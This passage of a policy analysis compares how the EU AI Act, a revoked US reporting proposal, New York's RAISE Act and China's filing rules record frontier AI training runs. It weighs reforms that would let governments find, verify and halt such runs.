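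President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148 (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-28*). The revocation immediately halted its requirements for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Commerce hadn't finalised its proposed rule, so the quarterly reports never began. Three days later, a second order told officials to look for actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*).

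A president could restart the reporting under the Defense Production Act without asking Congress, and a later president could end it just as quickly. The EU duty is harder to remove, because the Commission would have to propose a repeal and both Parliament and the Council would have to agree.

### New York and China

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to register with the state. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run intended to use that much compute, so the definition applies before the model is finished.

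The statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The rule covers training as well as sales, which would help a registry, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its contacts and its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which describes the bill before its final version. A company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the reported information changes materially, so it could apparently train several models before it had to file again.

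New York will learn more about internal models than the European Commission does. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, large developers must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries would help with a halt because the EU duty is weakest on internal use, but they cover risks rather than chips or FLOP.

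New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) ("New York will require OpenAI and Anthropic to report within 72 hours"). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state can act against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The law sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for certain filing failures, a negligible amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul was considering emergency shut-off mechanisms for models that act out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) ("Fines of up to $3 million and reports within 72 hours").

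China's system applies to AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and a filing before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The process concentrates on training data and on whether the model produces content the law forbids. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the filed services with their companies, provinces and filing dates.

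The Chinese lists show that a government can regularly publish the names of models and their makers, which the European Commission hasn't yet done. But the lists are a poor record of training, because the Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A small chatbot may therefore need a filing when a far larger research model doesn't.

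| Scheme | Who files | What the filing covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, for the EU market | The model's compute and how the provider estimated it | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will |
| US proposal of 2024, never in force | US persons and anyone in the US, for runs above 10^26 operations and very large clusters | Planned and current activities, then answers to detailed questions | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
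| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | The company, its contacts and its owners | Before developing or operating such a model in the state, then at least every two years |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | The service and its security assessment | Before public launch |

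### What the Commission could change by itself

The European Commission could get companies to file earlier by revising its guidelines. They could advise companies to estimate a run's compute when they reserve the chips, and warn that the Commission will treat a later estimate as a delay. Larkspur would then file when it booked its 10,000 chips, perhaps months before training. A company that ignored this advice would find it harder to explain a late filing.

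The Commission could also treat internal models more strictly. If Kestrel designs the training method for Larkspur's next commercial model, the Commission could treat Kestrel as essential to that product, and so as a model on the EU market. This would improve coverage of the models that matter most to a halt, but it is also the revision a company would be most likely to challenge, because Recital 97 exempts purely internal use and the Commission can't change a recital by itself.

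The Commission could improve the record by adding fields to the form in EU SEND for the location of the training, the chips, the start and end dates, the company that runs the data centre and any parent model used for distillation. However, Article 52 requires only the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition. To avoid this limit, the Commission could follow the two steps of the American proposal, accepting the short notification and then sending every notifier the same questions under Article 91. Providers of systemic-risk models must secure the physical infrastructure of their models, so officials have a good reason to ask where it is.

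The American estimate suggests how much work this would take. Commerce expected its detailed questions to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared that work, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That is a small burden for a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The AI Office would have a harder time, because its limited technical staff would have to read and compare the answers.

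Publishing the list would help with verification, since people who know of a missing model could report it. Chinese practice suggests that an entry might contain the model, the company and the date. To protect trade secrets, the Commission could hold back a model's name until its release and publish only the number of unreleased models in the record. That number alone would be useful to other governments, though it would reveal more if only one or two companies were likely to be training.

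The Commission could also negotiate the confidentiality arrangements that Article 78 requires for sharing records with foreign regulators. American states may face the same problem on a smaller scale. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through an existing financial-regulation platform. The EU has no such platform for AI with Washington or Beijing, and building one would require considerable trust on both sides.

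### What a delegated act could change

A delegated act could widen coverage by lowering the threshold. If the threshold had fallen since June 2024 at the rate of algorithmic improvement that MIRI cites, it would now be about a sixteenth of its present level. But a lower threshold would also extend the systemic-risk duties to ordinary models, which few governments would accept.

The Commission can also add indicators and benchmarks, such as one for models that improve greatly by working longer on each answer, or one for skill at AI research. These would catch some dangerous models that use little training compute, but they would hardly help with timing, because most can be applied only once there is a model that officials can test.

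Heim and Koessler suggest counting integer operations as well. The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, whereas the American order counted "integer or floating-point operations". If training with integers became common, a company could argue that most of its training fell outside the European count. It isn't clear whether the power to amend thresholds covers this change, but correcting the wording now would take very little effort.

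### What would need new legislation

The most useful legislative change might be a separate threshold for filing. The law could require companies to notify the Commission of training runs above 10^24 FLOP but apply the expensive duties only from 10^25 or higher. France and Germany could then have their relief for smaller developers without removing those developers from the record. The Commission would receive many more filings, most of them about models irrelevant to a halt.

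Reports from data-centre operators would help with both content and verification. EU energy-efficiency rules already require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, to report their energy use to an EU database, with an exception for defence. New legislation could add the number of AI chips and the identity of any customer that uses more than a set amount of compute. If Larkspur claimed 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its Finnish operator reported 2.3 × 10^25, the AI Office would see the difference without a whistleblower. Outside auditors could also check the developer's figures. Illinois will require independent audits of AI companies' compliance with its safety law from 2027, according to The Paypers.

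To cover unreleased models, the law would have to stop relying on placement on the market. It could require any company that sells an AI product in the EU, and anyone who trains models there, to report all their large training runs. The American proposal and New York's law both attach duties to training in this way. The law would still not cover military projects or foreign companies that neither sell AI products nor train models in the EU.

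A law that barred companies from starting a training run until 30 days after they filed would give officials time to object. Companies that plan ahead would lose little, because they could file while they prepared. A company that decided to extend a promising run would have to pause. Leaving 10,000 rented chips idle for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $14.4 million, and leaving 100,000 idle would cost $144 million. Legislators could reduce this cost by letting the Commission clear harmless runs early, as it does with many mergers.

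For a waiting period to be useful, the law would need to let the Commission order a developer not to start a run, or to stop one, and give the same order to the data centre's operator. It would also have to settle who decides that a run is dangerous, how fast a court reviews the decision, and who pays if the Commission is wrong. This would be the largest change, since the Act would then license training as well as regulate products.

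| Change | Who could make it | Tests it would help to meet | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing when the company reserves chips | Commission, in its guidelines | Timing | The guidelines don't bind companies |
| Questions about location, chips and dates after every filing | Commission, under Article 91 | Content, verification | Staff time and more secrets to protect |
| A public list | Commission | Verification | Disputes over trade secrets |
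| A lower threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Coverage | Full systemic-risk duties for smaller developers |
| A separate threshold for filing | New legislation | Coverage | Many more filings |
| Reports from data-centre operators | New legislation | Coverage, content, verification | Customers' confidentiality, and reach only within the EU |
| Reports on unreleased models | New legislation | Coverage | Legal challenges |
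| A waiting period | New legislation | Timing, power to stop | Idle chips |
| Orders to stop a run | New legislation | Power to stop | Compensation, court review and political resistance |

New legislation needn't take as long as the AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The Digital Omnibus took less than a year, but it mostly gave companies more time to comply, and a law that let officials stop training runs would meet far more opposition.

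### Secrecy and small firms

A useful registry would also be valuable to spies, because a list of the largest clusters and the measures that protect them would help a thief find the least protected one. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", and the document that told companies to file by email also asked the public how the department should collect and store that information.

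The registry should collect only what a government needs to find and check a training run. The Commission would need the site and the number of chips, but not the training code or the building's security plan. Developers could keep the detailed records themselves and deposit a digital fingerprint of them, so that officials could later detect any alteration. New York has a similar rule for published safety frameworks, under which a company may black out some passages but must keep the full text for five years.

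This protects companies fairly well against a leak from Brussels. It would reassure them less in a halt, which would need governments to exchange records. An American company may trust the AI Office with the location of a cluster and still object strongly to the Chinese government learning it. An international agency could receive the records and tell governments only about breaches, but it would have to earn trust before anyone sent it the real data.

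The burden on small firms depends almost entirely on the threshold. With H100s at 50% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million in chip time, and a company that can pay this can handle the paperwork. A run of 10^24 costs about $1.1 million, so a start-up could reasonably complain if it also had to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. At 10^22, where MIRI's proposed monitoring begins, a run costs about $11,000, and the burden becomes a serious objection because university groups would need approval for ordinary research.

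New York instead protects small firms with its revenue test. The test is sensible for a safety law but risky for a registry, because a laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would not have to register. Compute is a better way to separate large projects from small ones.

### Leaving the EU, and training outside it

Companies may withhold models from Europe rather than comply. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Under the present Act, a developer that leaves the EU market also leaves the Commission's record, so demanding too much could reduce coverage.

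The risk that companies leave the EU market depends on the reform. A few extra questions are unlikely to drive any of them out of a market worth billions, but a waiting period or an order to stop training might, particularly if competitors elsewhere faced neither. Companies would gain much less by leaving if other large markets adopted the same rules, so the EU has good reason to try to negotiate the stronger measures with those markets first.

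A company that stays in the EU market may still train in Texas or Guizhou, where EU officials can't walk into a data centre. European medicines law offers a partial solution. EU regulators inspect factories abroad that make medicines for European patients, and a manufacturer that refuses can lose its access to the market. The EU could do the same for AI models without needing authority over foreign territory, by making market access conditional on inspections or on the developer letting its cloud provider confirm the developer's compute to the AI Office.

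This works only while the developer wants European customers and its own government allows the inspection. China might forbid its companies to show their data centres to foreign officials, and the United States might do the same for its most advanced data centres. Offering market access would not help with the training of military models.

### The EU's legal powers

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. This is an awkward basis for a duty to report models that nobody will sell. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a broad EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it didn't help improve the internal market. A company could make a similar argument against a registry of research models.

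Defenders of a registry could reply that if Finland, France and Ireland each demanded different reports from data centres, cloud companies would find it harder to operate across borders, so a common rule would help the market. That argument is reasonably good for reports from operators, but weaker for an order to stop a secret research run, because the order's purpose is plainly security.

Europe addressed the equivalent problem for nuclear energy with a separate treaty. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires companies to tell the Commission about major nuclear investment projects at least three months before they sign the first supply contracts, or before work begins if they do it themselves. Euratom inspectors can enter civilian sites to check nuclear material, but they have no authority over material for defence. The treaty is a much better model for a halt than product law because it combines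 early notice with inspections. But every member state would have to ratify a comparable treaty for AI, and it would probably leave the same military gap.

### Whether a partial registry helps

Supporters of starting small, such as Hadfield and her co-authors, think governments learn by keeping records. Officials who had handled filings for several years would know the companies, the usual size of runs and the signs of a false figure. If a crisis led to a halt, they could start with a list instead of having to ask for information.

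The American case supports this only in part. Commerce sent out its survey within three months of the order, which suggests that a government with the right legal powers can collect a first round of answers quickly. Checking those answers takes longer, and Commerce never got as far as regular reports. The case therefore gives more support to building up inspections and reports from data centres than to lengthening the form.

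Critics of partial registries worry that filings could mislead governments and the public. A company under pressure to slow down could say that it had notified the Commission of its run and that nobody had objected, even though the Commission had no power to object. Ministers could see a growing list of models and think they knew about frontier training, when the list omitted the internal and military projects they most needed to find. Years of orderly filings might also make ever larger runs seem normal.

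Governments can use a registry to speed up AI development as well as to halt it. Commerce justified its proposal partly on the grounds that the information would help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of powerful models for defence. A European government worried about falling behind could use the registry to choose which companies to subsidise.

The worry about false assurance is strongest for a registry that only receives filings and cannot search for missing ones. The Commission could reduce it by publishing, beside the list, the kinds of training the list leaves out, and by stating that a filing is not an approval. Reports from data-centre operators would help more, because officials could use them to find errors in the list. A longer form sent only to the companies that already file would do little to answer the critics.
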